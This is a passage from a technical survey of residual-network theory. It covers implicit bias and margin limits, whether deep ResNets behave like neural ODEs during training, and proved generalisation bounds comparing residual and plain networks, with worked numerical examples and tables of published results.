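Two networks with the same limiting problem can reach different solutions, because the problem can have many stationary points, and a skip connection might affect which one training reaches. Drabik and colleagues tested a related effect by training two-layer ReLU classifiers on single-number inputs, using Adam, weak weight decay and 60 random seeds per setting. Networks with a skip connection consistently came close to the lowest possible regularised loss. Without one, the best runs also came close, but the average loss usually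 stayed well above it. However, the skip path in these experiments was learned and unpenalised, and it does not fade as a fixed copy does.

If the fixed skip path contributes less over time, the preference for low rank should strengthen towards that of the plain network. Jacot and Kaiser's idea of a rising effective depth also implies this.

### How long the limit takes

The modified margin approximates the normalised margin with a relative error of order

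(log t)^(−1/M).

The lower-order terms, including those from the skip connections, have a bound of the same order, because their contribution shrinks like 1/‖θ‖ and ‖θ‖ grows like (log t)^(1/M). For M = 50 and t = 10⁹, ignoring constants, the bound is 20.7^(−0.02), or about 0.94. It reaches 0.5 only when log t = 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. In a homogeneous network P is zero, and the corresponding error shrinks like 1/log t, which is about 0.05 at t = 10⁹.

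The ignored constants could matter, but the two-weight residual network can be solved exactly, so we can check their effect there. Let u = 1 + w₁. The output is then w₂ux, the same as in the plain two-weight network, except that u starts at 1 instead of near 0. With one example, x = y = 1, and w₁ = w₂ = 0 at the start, both networks approach equal weights in the limit. But after a training time of 10⁹, w₁ in the residual network is only 82% of w₂. For w₁ to reach 99% of w₂, the output must grow to about 9,900 and the loss must fall to about 10⁻⁴³⁰⁰.

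Depth makes the delay much longer. In a chain of 50 one-weight residual blocks, (1 + w)⁵⁰x, with all the weights equal, an output of 25 needs only w = 0.067 and already gives a loss of about 10⁻¹¹. The term that survives in the limit, w⁵⁰, is then about 10⁻⁵⁹. It makes up half the output only when w reaches about 72 and the output about 10⁹³. No feasible training run gets near that point, so at any realistic stage of training almost all of this network's output depends on skip connections that the limiting theory omits.

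Margin theory can still be useful when convergence is slow. Vardi describes a result by Shamir that linear classifiers generalise well because they reach a sufficiently large margin on most of the training data long before their direction converges. This argument does not support the conclusion about skip connections, because a residual network's behaviour before the limit depends on the terms that later vanish.

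Starting weights also matter more when training stops early. Vardi cites work on linear networks with diagonal weight matrices, trained until the loss reached a fixed level such as 10⁻¹⁰. With small starting weights, deeper networks favoured sparse solutions. With starting weights large relative to the target loss, they behaved like a kernel method and minimised the Euclidean norm. A skip connection changes the starting function, which may be part of how it helps. An analysis of infinite training time gives the same limiting optimisation problem for every starting point that separates the data, so it doesn't capture most of this effect.

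### Normalisation layers

Cai and colleagues' theory excludes normalisation layers. The output of such a layer stays bounded however large its input becomes, so its degree is effectively 0, and their definition is useful only for degrees of 1 or more. The same problem rules out softmax attention, and therefore standard transformers. They expected that a broader definition could include both and left this to future work. No extension to normalisation layers seems to have appeared by late 2026. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends the margin results to two optimisers used in practice, but only for homogeneous networks.

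Kunin and colleagues' theory covers networks with normalisation. For a standard ResNet-18, the limiting problem minimises only the norm of the last layer's weights and biases. The earlier layers, which contain all the skip connections, affect the solution only through the features they can produce. If the network is expressive enough to produce any set of normalised features for its training examples, every global optimum shows neural collapse. This result holds for both plain and residual networks, but it describes only the training examples. They also acknowledge that this phase of training converges slowly, or becomes visible only at impractically low losses.

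With batch normalisation, gradient descent can approach a solution other than the largest-margin one. For linear models, *The Implicit Bias of Batch Normalization in Linear Models* (2023) proves that it approaches a uniform margin, meaning that all training examples have the same margin, not just the closest ones. A similar result holds for patches of the input in linear convolutional networks with a single filter. The paper constructs two learning problems in which the classifier with uniform margins across patches is guaranteed higher test accuracy than the largest-margin classifier.

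## Does training keep a very deep residual network smooth from layer to layer?

The margin results let training time go to infinity at a fixed depth, while another line of theory lets the depth go to infinity. If neighbouring blocks of a very deep residual network have nearly the same weights, and each block changes its input only slightly, the hidden state follows a smooth path that approximates the solution of a differential equation. If gradient descent preserved this smoothness during training, that would be a form of implicit regularisation.

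### A residual block as one step of a differential equation

Take a network of L blocks with branch scale 1/L:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + (1/L)·f(xₖ, θₖ₊₁),

where θₖ₊₁ holds the weights of block k+1. Let s = k/L measure how far a signal has travelled through the network, from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. Each block moves the state by a step of length 1/L times a velocity f. This is Euler's method, the simplest numerical way to solve

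dx/ds = f(x(s), θ(s)).

When f is a neural network, this equation is a neural ODE (ordinary differential equation). For example, if every block computes x + x/L, the equation is dx/ds = x, and its solution multiplies the input by e, about 2.718. Ten blocks multiply it by 2.594 and 100 blocks by 2.705.

A residual network can fail to match a differential equation if its weights change abruptly between blocks. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, give an example in which each branch outputs θ² and the weights alternate between 1 and −1. The network adds 1 to its input at any depth. A differential equation whose weights move continuously between 1 and −1 adds the average of θ² along the way, which is 1/3, so the gap stays at 2/3 however many blocks the network has. For a network with L blocks, the paper's general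 error bound is proportional to 1/L times the rate at which the branches change with depth. If neighbouring branches are unrelated, that rate grows like L and cancels the benefit of extra blocks.

A neural ODE also can't compute everything a ResNet can. Two solutions of the same equation never meet, so a neural ODE whose state is a single number must keep its inputs in order. Sander and colleagues trained 300-layer ResNets to compute x²/2 and −x²/2. The hidden states followed smooth, separate paths for x²/2, but rough, crossing paths for −x²/2, which reverses the order of positive inputs.

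### Training for a limited time

Marion, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Regularization of Deep Residual Networks towards Neural ODEs*, proved that a network that starts as a discretised ODE can remain one during training. Their blocks compute

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + (1/(L√m))·Vₖ₊₁ σ(Wₖ₊₁xₖ/√q),

where q is the width of the hidden state, m is the width of the branch and σ is a smooth, bounded activation. Every Vₖ starts at zero, and every Wₖ starts as a copy of the same random matrix. This is a weight-tied initialisation, although the copies can diverge once training begins. The untrained network copies its input, which corresponds to the equation dx/ds = 0.

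They trained with gradient flow on the squared error and limited the size of the gradients. They also multiplied the blocks' gradients by L, because the factor 1/L in each block would otherwise make them vanish. At every training time up to T, neighbouring layers then satisfy

‖Vₖ₊₁ − Vₖ‖ ≤ K/L and ‖Wₖ₊₁ − Wₖ‖ ≤ K/L,

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries and K does not depend on L. Doubling the depth halves the largest possible change between neighbours.

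Neighbouring blocks receive inputs that differ by only about 1/L, and the error signals that reach them in backpropagation are equally close. Two blocks with the same weights therefore get almost the same update. Small differences can still compound. If the weights of two neighbours differ by D, the difference grows at a rate of at most αD + β/L for constants α and β. If the difference starts at zero, it is at most K/L after training time T, where K = βTe^(αT). With α = β = 1, K is 2.7 for T = 1 and about 220,000 for T = 10. In experiments the difference shrank like 1/L, as predicted, and grew much more slowly with training time than this bound allows.

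As L tends to infinity, the weights converge to a continuous function of depth and training time, and the hidden states converge to the solution of the neural ODE with those weights. The proof also covers other smooth branches, including convolutional ones, and any starting weights that vary smoothly with depth.

### Training until the loss reaches zero

K grows without limit as T increases, so this bound is no use for training that continues indefinitely. For that case, Marion and colleagues assumed that the branch width m is at least a constant times the number of training examples n. They proved that a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition then holds near the starting weights, meaning that the squared size of the gradient is at least μ times the loss, for some μ > 0. Under gradient flow the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared size of the gradient, so it falls at least as fast as e^(−μt),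 and the weights converge before they leave the region where the condition holds. In the limit of infinite depth and time, the network becomes a neural ODE that fits the training data exactly.

A width proportional to n is a mild requirement compared with earlier results, which needed much wider networks or special data. The other conditions are harder to meet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each and ten classes, so the theorem would require a hidden state of at least 3,082 coordinates and branches at least 50,000 units wide. The weights of each block could then move by at most 0.00004, while W starts with a norm of at least about 12,000. This is close to the kernel regime. The targets must also be small, and the limit on their average squared size shrinks like 1/n⁴, so ten times as many examples make the limit 10,000 times smaller. The theorem for limited training time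 has neither restriction.

### What kind of regularisation this is

Most of the weight settings that fit the training data vary irregularly from layer to layer. When all layers start with the same weights, gradient flow reaches a setting that varies smoothly, so it is biased towards some solutions. Results on margins, norms and rank usually also identify a quantity that training minimises, but Marion and colleagues left open whether their neural ODE minimises any measure of complexity, and how well it generalises.

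Training also preserves the smoothness of the starting weights rather than creating it, much as gradient descent kept part of the starting matrix in the 2×2 example.

A smooth network can still overfit. In synthetic experiments, Marion and colleagues trained a 64-block network on 50 examples whose targets were random numbers unrelated to the inputs. The loss decayed to zero and the weights still appeared to vary smoothly with depth, but the network could not have learned anything useful for new examples. Limits on the size of the weights and on their change between layers do reduce the complexity of a neural ODE, and some bounds on test error use this. Since both limits grow with training time, Marion and colleagues see them as an argument for stopping early.

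### The CIFAR-10 test

Marion and colleagues then trained convolutional networks with 256 blocks, batch normalisation and branch scale 1/L on CIFAR-10. They compared tied starting weights with the usual independent ones. To judge whether the trained weights were smooth, they plotted some of them against depth. The table gives median accuracies over five runs, in per cent.

| Activation | Starting weights | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Smooth after training? |
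|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | tied | 80.5 | 79.9 | yes |
| GELU | independent | 89.8 | 85.7 | no |
| ReLU | tied | 97.4 | 88.1 | no |
| ReLU | independent | 98.4 | 88.4 | no |

The smooth network has the smallest generalisation gap, 0.6 points, but also the lowest test accuracy. It fits the training images much worse than the others do, so its small gap is not evidence of useful regularisation. It may fit poorly because the tied start makes some good solutions hard to reach, as identical starting layers did in the half-turn example. The two ReLU networks have similar training accuracies, and their test accuracies differ by only 0.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

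The theorem excludes ReLU, and Marion and colleagues constructed an example to show why. In a version with 200 blocks, each block computes x + ReLU(wx)/200 for a single number x, and the target is 2x. The weights start alternately at −0.005 and 0.005. For a positive input, the ReLU outputs zero in every block with a negative weight, so those blocks have zero gradient and their weights never change. The other 100 blocks have to double the input, and their weights grow to about 1.39. Neighbouring weights that started 0.01 apart end about 1.4 apart, and this final difference does not shrink as depth increases.

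### Branch scale and random weights

Independent starting weights also call for a different branch scale. Marion, Fermanian and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime*, analysed untrained networks with blocks x + αV·ReLU(Wx). The expected squared distance between the first and last hidden states, as a fraction of the first state's squared length, is

(1 + α²/2)ᴸ − 1.

The table gives this fraction for L = 1,000.

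| Branch scale α | Expected squared distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 10¹⁷⁶ |
| 1/√L | 0.65 |
| 1/L | 0.0005 |

When the blocks have independent weights, the signal explodes with α = 1, and the network almost copies its input with α = 1/L. Only α = 1/√L avoids both. Independent blocks change the state in unrelated directions, so their effects partly cancel, and L changes of size α move it by only about α√L. Blocks with similar weights change the state in similar directions and move it by about αL, so smoothly varying weights need α = 1/L.

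With independent Gaussian weights and α = 1/√L, a simple residual network converges to a stochastic differential equation as depth grows. The state still follows a continuous path, but random noise at every point makes it jagged. In the 2022 study, the scale that separated explosion from copying moved gradually from 1/√L to 1/L as the initial weights became smoother across layers.

They then trained these networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for ten epochs, with a tuned learning rate for each setting. Networks failed to learn when the branch scale was too large for the smoothness of their starting weights. When the scale was too small, accuracy hardly changed, with perhaps a slight fall on CIFAR-10. The smoothness of the trained weights depended strongly on the starting weights.

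### What trained weights look like

Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, measured how trained weights vary with depth, using fully connected networks of up to 10,321 layers and convolutional ones of up to 121 blocks. They found three patterns:

- **Tanh, fully connected.** The weights varied smoothly with depth after rescaling, without explicit regularisation. Removing the small amount of noise around the smooth trend did not change the loss.
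- **ReLU, fully connected.** The weights had a smooth trend plus substantial noise. Removing the noise made the training loss about ten times higher, so the network was using it.
- **ReLU, convolutional, on CIFAR-10.** The largest weights hardly shrank with depth, and a small number of them seemed to dominate. Neither an ordinary nor a stochastic differential equation describes this pattern.

Even the smooth tanh networks did not match the standard neural ODE. Their weights shrank with depth, roughly like L^(−0.3) on synthetic data. At L = 10,000 this factor is 0.06, and tanh(0.06) is almost 0.06, so the activation has almost no effect within any one block. Cohen and colleagues proved that these networks converge to a linear differential equation as depth grows, so a very deep one approaches a linear function of its input.

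In *Convergence and Regularization Properties of Gradient Descent for Deep Residual Networks*, Cont, Rossier and Xu (2023) studied residual networks with branch scale 1/√L, smooth activations and one weight matrix per block. They proved that gradient descent brings the loss close to zero if the initial weights and loss are small and the training inputs are nearly perpendicular. For 1,000 training inputs of length 1, their proof requires the similarity of any two to be below 0.000125.

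Under these conditions neighbouring weight matrices still differ by at most a constant times 1/L, but the weights are only about 1/√L in size. After rescaling the weights to a fixed size, neighbours can differ by about 1/√L, which is 0.01 for L = 10,000 layers, compared with 0.0001 in the smooth regime. If the rescaled weights converge quickly enough as depth grows, their limit has finite 2-variation, meaning that the sum of its squared changes stays bounded however finely one divides the depth. Functions with finite 2-variation can be much rougher than those Marion and colleagues' theorem allows. But Cont and colleagues assumed that a limit exists and did not prove that it is random.

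In experiments with a trainable branch scale, training moved the scale towards 1/√L, though not exactly to it. When the scale was fixed, losses were lowest for scales near 1/√L.

### Blocks that line up

The functions that blocks compute can change smoothly across layers even if the weights do not, because two blocks with very different weights can compute similar functions, for example if their hidden units are in a different order. Li and Papyan (2024), in *Residual Alignment*, therefore compared the blocks' derivatives. For each block of a trained ResNet, they computed the matrix of derivatives of the branch's output with respect to its input, and the matrix's singular vectors, which show the directions it stretches most.

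In 16-block networks, the leading singular vectors lined up across blocks, so different blocks amplified the same directions. The hidden state of each image moved along a nearly straight line in equal steps. The largest singular value in block i was about 1/i, which fits equal steps. A state that grows by 1 at each block has lengths 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the blocks multiply it by 1 + 1, 1 + 1/2 and 1 + 1/3. Fully connected networks had at most as many strongly amplified directions as classes.

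The alignment was absent before training, so training created it. It also did not appear in networks without skip connections, which Li and Papyan tested with 8 blocks because the 16-block versions failed to converge.

However, they used strong weight decay (0.1 for convolutional networks, 1,000 times the value in the original ResNets), and found that it strengthened the alignment. Spreading an amplification over many one-layer blocks takes much smaller weights, as the results on representation cost showed, so weight decay favours spreading it. Li and Papyan's theory supports this, but it also relies on an explicit regulariser. In a simplified model that penalises the squared derivatives of the blocks, they proved that one of the optimal solutions has aligned blocks of equal strength.

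They observed alignment in networks that generalise well, but their best CIFAR-10 network reached only 88.5% accuracy, and they did not test whether stronger alignment lowers test error. They hypothesised that misclassified images start on the wrong class's path in the early layers, which would make those layers the most important for generalisation.

### A smooth path through rough weights

In *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, Chizat (2025) proved that a network can follow a differential equation even if its weights do not vary smoothly from layer to layer. He considered networks of depth L with standard independent starting weights, where each block adds the average output of M hidden units, multiplied by 1/L. As L grows, training by gradient descent converges to the training of a limiting equation called the Neural Mean ODE, for any M, even M = 1.

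Over a short stretch of a very deep network, the state passes through many blocks but barely changes, so it responds to their average effect. In Sander and colleagues' example with alternating weights, averaging the branches' outputs gives 1, which matches the network's output, while interpolating the weights gives 1/3. An equation that averages over the random weights of many blocks can therefore be accurate even when neighbouring blocks have unrelated weights.

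After a fixed number of training steps, the difference between the network and its limit is at most of order

1/L + 1/√(LM).

In Chizat's experiments, the error after 100 steps was close to 0.15/L + 0.22/√(LM), where L is the number of blocks and M is the number of hidden units per block. The first term is the usual error of Euler's method, and the second comes from averaging over a finite number of random units. With one hidden unit per block, the error is 0.024 for 100 blocks and 0.002 for 10,000.

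Marion and colleagues concluded that networks with independent starting weights do not discretise a neural ODE, because their weights are not smooth. But the GELU network with independent weights in the CIFAR-10 table might still be close to a mean ODE, because it also had branch scale 1/L. Chizat's theorem does not cover this network, because it used batch normalisation and trained for 180 epochs, and the theorem's constants can grow with the number of steps.

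The branch scale also determines whether the features inside each block change. Suppose a network has L = 10,000 blocks and training has to change its output by about 1, with all the blocks contributing equally and in the same direction. Each block then has to change its contribution by 0.0001. With branch scale 1/√L = 0.01, this is 1% of the contribution's size, so the block's weights barely move and its output depends on them almost linearly. With branch scale 1/L = 0.0001, the change is as large as the contribution itself, and the block has to learn new features. The larger scale therefore puts each block in a version of the kernel regime, even though the hidden states can still change.

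According to Chizat, Bordelon et al. and Yang et al. both arrived at the scale 1/√L in 2023 and noticed that it linearises the blocks. He cites experiments by Dey et al. (2025) in which 1/√L seemed to perform less well, while transformers with a 1/L scale performed best in large-scale language modelling. These results are mainly about how to train large models efficiently. Chizat's theorems do not cover test error, and a network can learn features and still overfit.

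### Are ordinary ResNets in the smooth regime?

Ordinary ResNets are probably not in the smooth regime. They have no 1/L factor, and they use ReLUs and independent starting weights, either of which was enough to lose smoothness in the CIFAR-10 test. De and Smith calculate that, even with batch normalisation, the branch at block l is about 1/√l the size of the skip path, which is closer to the stochastic scaling than to 1/L. The convolutional networks, which are the most like ordinary ResNets of those Cohen and colleagues tested, fitted neither kind of equation.

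Adding the 1/L factor does no harm at normal depths. Sander and colleagues trained 101-layer ResNets with and without it, and the test accuracies were 95.5% for both on CIFAR-10, and 77.9% and 77.8% on ImageNet. But the factor alone does not make a network follow an ODE closely. They tested this with a training method that saves memory by recovering each hidden state from the next one, as if running the equation backwards:

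xₖ ≈ xₖ₊₁ − (1/L)·f(xₖ₊₁, θₖ₊₁).

The method works if every block makes a small enough change, even if the weights don't vary smoothly from layer to layer. It succeeded for very deep networks on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it failed for the 101-layer ResNet, even when applied only to a stage of 23 blocks. The blocks in a ResNet of normal depth therefore make changes that are too large for the method's approximation.

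Forcing the layers to be alike also lowers accuracy. Sander and colleagues trained an ImageNet network whose blocks shared weights within each stage, and it reached 73.1%. They then copied those weights into a network with 100 blocks per stage, let the blocks differ and continued training. This raised the accuracy to 75.1%, still 2.7 points below the ordinary 101-layer ResNet. Layer-to-layer smoothness therefore can't be the reason ordinary ResNets generalise well, because they seem to lack it and the networks that have it do worse.

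## Do proved bounds on test error favour residual networks?

Most of the theories so far describe which solution training reaches, but few show how well that solution predicts new examples. A generalisation bound guarantees that, with high probability over the random draw of n training examples, every network in some set has a test error of at most its training error plus an extra term. The extra term grows with the size of the set and shrinks with n. The AdaNet theorem on dense connections is a bound of this kind.

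The simplest version covers a finite set of N functions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the test error of each is at most

training error + √(ln(N/δ) / 2n).

With a million functions, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the extra term is 1.3 percentage points. The 110-layer ResNet has 1.7 million weights. If each is a 32-bit number, there are about 2^(54 million) possible settings, and the extra term is 1,940 percentage points. Error can't exceed 100%, so this bound is vacuous, meaning that it guarantees nothing. Better bounds need a better measure of size than the number of settings.

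A bound that supports the claim that skip connections regularise should be smaller for a residual network than for a matched plain one, and it should track measured test error. A smaller bound alone is weak evidence because it is only an upper limit, and the network with the larger bound may still have the lower error.

### Covering numbers

A covering number extends the finite count to infinite sets. It is the smallest number of balls of radius ε needed to cover the set. For example, if a network computes wx with w between −1 and 1, its outputs at x = 1 fill an interval of length 2, which ten balls of radius 0.1 cover.

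He, Liu and Tao (2019) proved in *Why ResNet Works?* that the covering number of a network with skip connections is at most the product of the covering numbers of its weight layers, whether those layers sit on the main chain or on a side path. (This is not the He who wrote the ResNet papers.) For example, two layers with covering numbers of 10 and 20 give at most 200. An identity skip connection has no weights, so its covering number is 1 and it leaves the product unchanged. Plain networks have a bound of the same form.

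They concluded that skip connections do not harm generalisation. Since skip connections also lower the training error, the test error should fall too. On this account, ResNets do better because of better optimisation, and there is no reason to expect a smaller generalisation gap.

Even the conclusion that skip connections do no harm is incomplete, because each layer's covering number depends on how large its inputs can become. Suppose no branch can lengthen its input. A plain stack of 16 branches then never lengthens the signal, but each of 16 residual blocks can double its length, making it 65,536 times as long by the end. Fengxiang He and colleagues acknowledged that skip connections could affect the main chain's factors in this way, and left the mechanism as an open problem.

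Their bound for a 34-layer ResNet has a main term of

36·√R·(ln n)/n.

R grows in proportion to the summed squared lengths of the training inputs and to ln(2W²), where W is the largest layer width. For ImageNet, with inputs of length 1 and W = 512, these two factors alone make the term 1.6, which is already vacuous. R also contains products of weight-matrix norms. This suggests using weight decay to keep the norms small, but that advice applies equally to plain networks.

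### Bounds based on the size of the weights

Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2019), in *Are deep ResNets provably better than linear predictors?*, bounded the Rademacher complexity of residual networks with blocks x + Vσ(Ux). If the inputs have length at most B, and every V and U has a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of at most M, the complexity of L blocks is at most

B(1 + 2M²)ᴸ / √n.

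With L = 100 blocks and M = 0.1, the factor (1 + 2M²)ᴸ is about 7.2. If M shrinks like 1/√L, the factor stays bounded as L grows.

An earlier bound of the same type for plain networks has the factor (2C)ᴸ, where C is the largest norm of any layer. This factor also stays bounded as depth grows if C is ½, but a 100-layer network then shrinks its input by a factor of at least 2¹⁰⁰. To copy 64 numbers, a plain layer needs a matrix of norm 8, and 100 such layers give a factor of about 10¹²⁰. A residual block copies its input when its weights are zero. By this measure, residual networks have a much smaller bound than plain networks that carry the same signal.

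The result is weaker for ordinary ResNets, which do not have such small weights. A 64×64 matrix with standard random starting weights has a norm of about 11, so each block multiplies the bound by 257, and ten blocks multiply it by about 10²⁴. The advantage also comes partly from leaving the identity out of the norm, as in the noise-stability measurements. The bound of He, Liu and Tao measures each matrix's distance from a fixed reference matrix, and choosing the identity as the reference would give a plain network some of the same advantage.

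### The weighted path norm

E, Ma and Wang (2019), in *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Residual Networks*, used a norm that follows each path through the network. Their networks compute h₀ = Vx, then hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Uₗσ(Wₗhₗ₋₁) for each block, and finally f = u·h_L. The weighted path norm is

‖θ‖_P = ‖ |u|ᵀ(I + 3|U_L||W_L|) … (I + 3|U₁||W₁|)|V| ‖₁,

where |A| replaces every entry of A by its absolute value and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute entries. Each path contributes the product of the weights along it, multiplied by 3 for every nonlinearity it passes through. Paths with many nonlinearities therefore cost more.

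Suppose a network has two blocks and every quantity in it is a single number, with V = u = 1, U₁W₁ = 0.5 and U₂W₂ = 0.2. The norm is (1 + 1.5)(1 + 0.6) = 4, and the four paths contribute as follows.

| Path | Product of weights | Factor for nonlinearities | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips both branches | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First branch only | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Second branch only | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
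| Both branches | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 |

E and colleagues proved that the Rademacher complexity of all residual networks with a norm of at most Q is at most 3Q√(2 ln(2d)/n), where d is the number of input dimensions and n is the number of training examples. This formula does not include depth or width. But the resulting bound on the gap between training and test error is large even for small norms. For a squared loss capped at 1 and 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, the bound is 1.19 when the norm is 4. Reducing it to about 0.1 would take around 7 million images. The norm also grows quickly with depth, reaching about 3 × 10²¹ with 54 single-number blocks like the first one in the example.

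They then added the norm to the training loss as a penalty and bounded the test error of the best solution by terms of order 1/(Lm) and 1/√n, where m is the width of the branches. They made the same calculation for three other norms. The table shows how the second term grows, ignoring constants and logarithms, and its value for L = 50, m = 100 and n = 1,000,000.

| Norm | Network | Second term | Value |
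|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted path norm | residual | 1/√n | 0.001 |
| Ordinary path norm | residual | 2ᴸ/√n | 10¹² |
| Spectral norm | plain | (Lm)^(3/2)/√n | 354 |
| Variational norm | plain | L^(3/2)·√m/√n | 3.5 |

The first two rows describe the same residual networks, but their values differ by a factor of about 10¹⁵. The choice of norm and proof technique can therefore matter far more than the architecture, so the small value in the first row is not evidence that plain networks generalise worse.

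The theorem also assumes that a network with one hidden layer can represent the target function with a finite norm. The proof turns this shallow network into a deep residual one. Each of the L blocks computes m of the hidden units from an unchanged copy of the input and adds the result to a running total. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) uses the same construction for activations other than ReLU. The construction shows that a deep residual network can do as well as a shallow one with Lm units, but not that depth or skip connections help.

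The penalty is an explicit regulariser, and the theorem assumes that training finds the best penalised solution. E and colleagues acknowledged that their work does not explain why ResNets do well without regularisation.

### Networks that gradient descent reaches

In *Algorithm-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Deep Residual Networks*, Frei, Cao and Gu (2019) followed gradient descent from random starting weights instead of assuming that training finds the best solution. They studied ReLU networks with a branch scale of at most a constant times 1/L, on two-class problems with inputs of length 1. They also ruled out random labels by assuming that some infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and bounded coefficients classifies every possible example with a margin of at least γ.

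The weights of a very wide network barely move during training, so gradient descent chooses from a much smaller set of networks than all possible ones. Frei and colleagues proved that this set is small enough to give a small generalisation gap but still contains networks with low training error. To guarantee a test error of ε at some step of training, they need about ε⁻⁴ examples and a width of about ε⁻¹⁴, multiplied by powers of 1/γ. For a test error of 10%, that is 10,000 examples and 10¹⁴ units per layer, before the other factors.

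Frei and colleagues proved a bound on the test error of residual networks in which the required width and number of examples grow at most logarithmically with depth. In the corresponding theorem for plain networks, which Cao and Gu had proved earlier, both grow exponentially with depth. Frei and colleagues presented this difference as an explanation of why residual networks are preferable.

The argument relies on the branch scale as much as on the skip connection. Ordinary ResNets have no 1/L factor, and only batch normalisation keeps their branches small. The setting is also close to the kernel regime, where the best plain and residual kernels often perform similarly. A plain network might also need far fewer examples than Cao and Gu's theorem requires.

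### Differences between successive layers

Marion (2023), in *Generalization bounds for neural ordinary differential equations and deep residual networks*, bounded the test error of networks whose weights change slowly with depth. The blocks compute xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + (1/L)·Wₖ₊₁σ(xₖ). The absolute entries of each weight matrix add up to at most R, and no entry changes by more than K/L from one layer to the next. The gap between test and training loss is then at most

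B(d+1)√(ln(Rdn)/n) + Bd²√K/n^(1/4) + (B/√n)·√(ln(1/δ)),

where d is the width and B depends on R, the size of the data and the steepness of the loss and activation.

The depth L does not appear in the bound because extra layers add little freedom when the weights change slowly from layer to layer. If K = 0, all layers share the same weights and the second term disappears. With independent starting weights, K grows in proportion to L, so the bound grows like √L. A bound that Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky proved in 2017 also grows like √L for these residual networks, and it requires no condition on successive layers.

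The bound is far too large to be informative. With R = K = 1, inputs and targets of length at most 1, and a loss and activation of slope at most 1, B is about 86. For networks of width 30 trained on the 60,000 images of MNIST, the bound's second term alone is about 4,900, while the loss cannot exceed 3.7. Getting this term below 1 would take more than 10¹⁹ examples.

A bound can be too large and still depend on the right quantity, so Marion compared the weight differences between successive layers with the generalisation gap in 1,000-layer networks of width 30. Networks with larger differences had larger gaps, but they had trained for different numbers of epochs, from 1 to 30, and longer training could increase both.

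A second experiment added a term to the loss that penalised the differences. This narrowed the generalisation gap but did not improve the test loss. A penalty on the largest difference, the quantity in the theorem, was not effective even at narrowing the gap. The bound therefore partly tracks the gap but gives no way to lower test loss. Neither the theorem nor the experiments compare residual networks with plain ones, and ordinary ResNets do not seem to satisfy the theorem's condition on successive layers.

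### A target that kernels learn poorly

Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, took a different approach and constructed functions that a residual network learns from far fewer examples than any kernel method. The target is

H(x) = F(x) + α·G(F(x)),

where F is a simple function that provides most of the signal, G is a more complicated function of F's output, and α is small. The learner is a three-layer ReLU network with one skip connection, which lets the output use the first hidden layer directly as well as through the second.

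In their hard case, each of the d input coordinates can be positive or negative. F picks out k of them and rescales them to ±1, and G multiplies the k values together. A method that learns only F has a squared error of about α². Stochastic gradient descent on the residual network reduces this to about α⁴, ignoring constants, using on the order of d/α⁸ examples. Their explanation is that the first layer learns an approximation of F and passes it forward, so the second layer only has to learn G. Both layers have to train together because the second might be unable to correct the first's initial errors.

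A kernel method has to learn the product from scratch with only one coefficient per training example, and there are d(d−1)…(d−k+1)/k! possible sets of k coordinates. If there are fewer than a thousandth as many examples as sets, the squared error exceeds α²/16 for at least 99% of the targets, whatever the kernel. For d = 1,000 and k = 4, this applies to up to 41 million examples.

The guarantees favour the residual network over kernel methods only when the input dimension d is very large. Allen-Zhu and Li illustrate them with α = d^(−0.1), for which the residual network reaches an error of α^3.9 with about d^1.8 examples. This error is below the kernel limit of α²/16 only when d exceeds about 2 million, whereas a CIFAR photograph has 3,072 coordinates.

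Experiments showed the effect at a much smaller scale, with 30 input coordinates, α = 0.3 and 500 or 1,000 training examples. Only the residual network learned any of the complicated part of the target. Kernel methods learned none of it, nor did fully connected networks with two or three layers, even after a search over learning rates and weight decay. The residual network's advantage disappeared when the complicated part was at least as large as the simple part.

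This is some of the most direct theoretical evidence that a skip connection helps a network generalise from few examples. But the target function has the same form as a residual block, so it suits the architecture, and the theorem only proves an advantage over kernels. Allen-Zhu and Li state that they have not proved an advantage over fully connected networks.

They also found a problem for bounds that assume training reaches solutions with small weights. For a target that multiplies six of 40 coordinates, they built a two-layer network with small weights and a test error of at most 0.12. Stochastic gradient descent with 5,000 examples never got the test error below 0.69, whatever the width, learning rate or weight decay.

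### Residual networks and linear predictors

Linear predictors are a weaker benchmark, but for them there is a guarantee for almost any residual branch. Shamir (2018), in *Are ResNets Provably Better than Linear Predictors?*, studied networks of the form

w·(x + V·f(x)),

where f can be any network of any depth and w and V are trainable. Every local minimum has a loss no higher than that of the best linear predictor on the same data. The theorem assumes only a smooth, convex loss and mild smoothness conditions.

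At a local minimum the gradient for w is zero, so with a squared loss the prediction errors are uncorrelated with x + V·f(x). If w is not zero, the gradient for V is zero only if the errors are also uncorrelated with f(x). Together, these conditions imply that the errors are uncorrelated with x, so no linear function of x can improve on the network. The case w = 0 needs a separate argument about curvature.

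The theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches a local minimum. The weights might grow without limit, and a nearly flat point far from the origin can have a much higher loss. Shamir did prove that stochastic gradient descent on a slightly modified architecture competes with linear predictors. When applied to a training set, the theorem bounds only training loss, so a network that memorises random labels satisfies the bound.

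Yun and colleagues showed that a plain network can lack this property. Their example has six points, x = 0 to 5, with targets such as −1, 0, 3, 2, 5 and 6. The best straight line has a mean squared error of 0.533. No local minimum of a plain network with one hidden ReLU has a lower error than that, but a residual network with one hidden ReLU reaches 0.518 or lower. The residual network has five weights and the plain network has four. The residual network's function can slope on both sides of its bend, while the plain network's function is always flat on one side. A wider plain network could do the same as the residual network.

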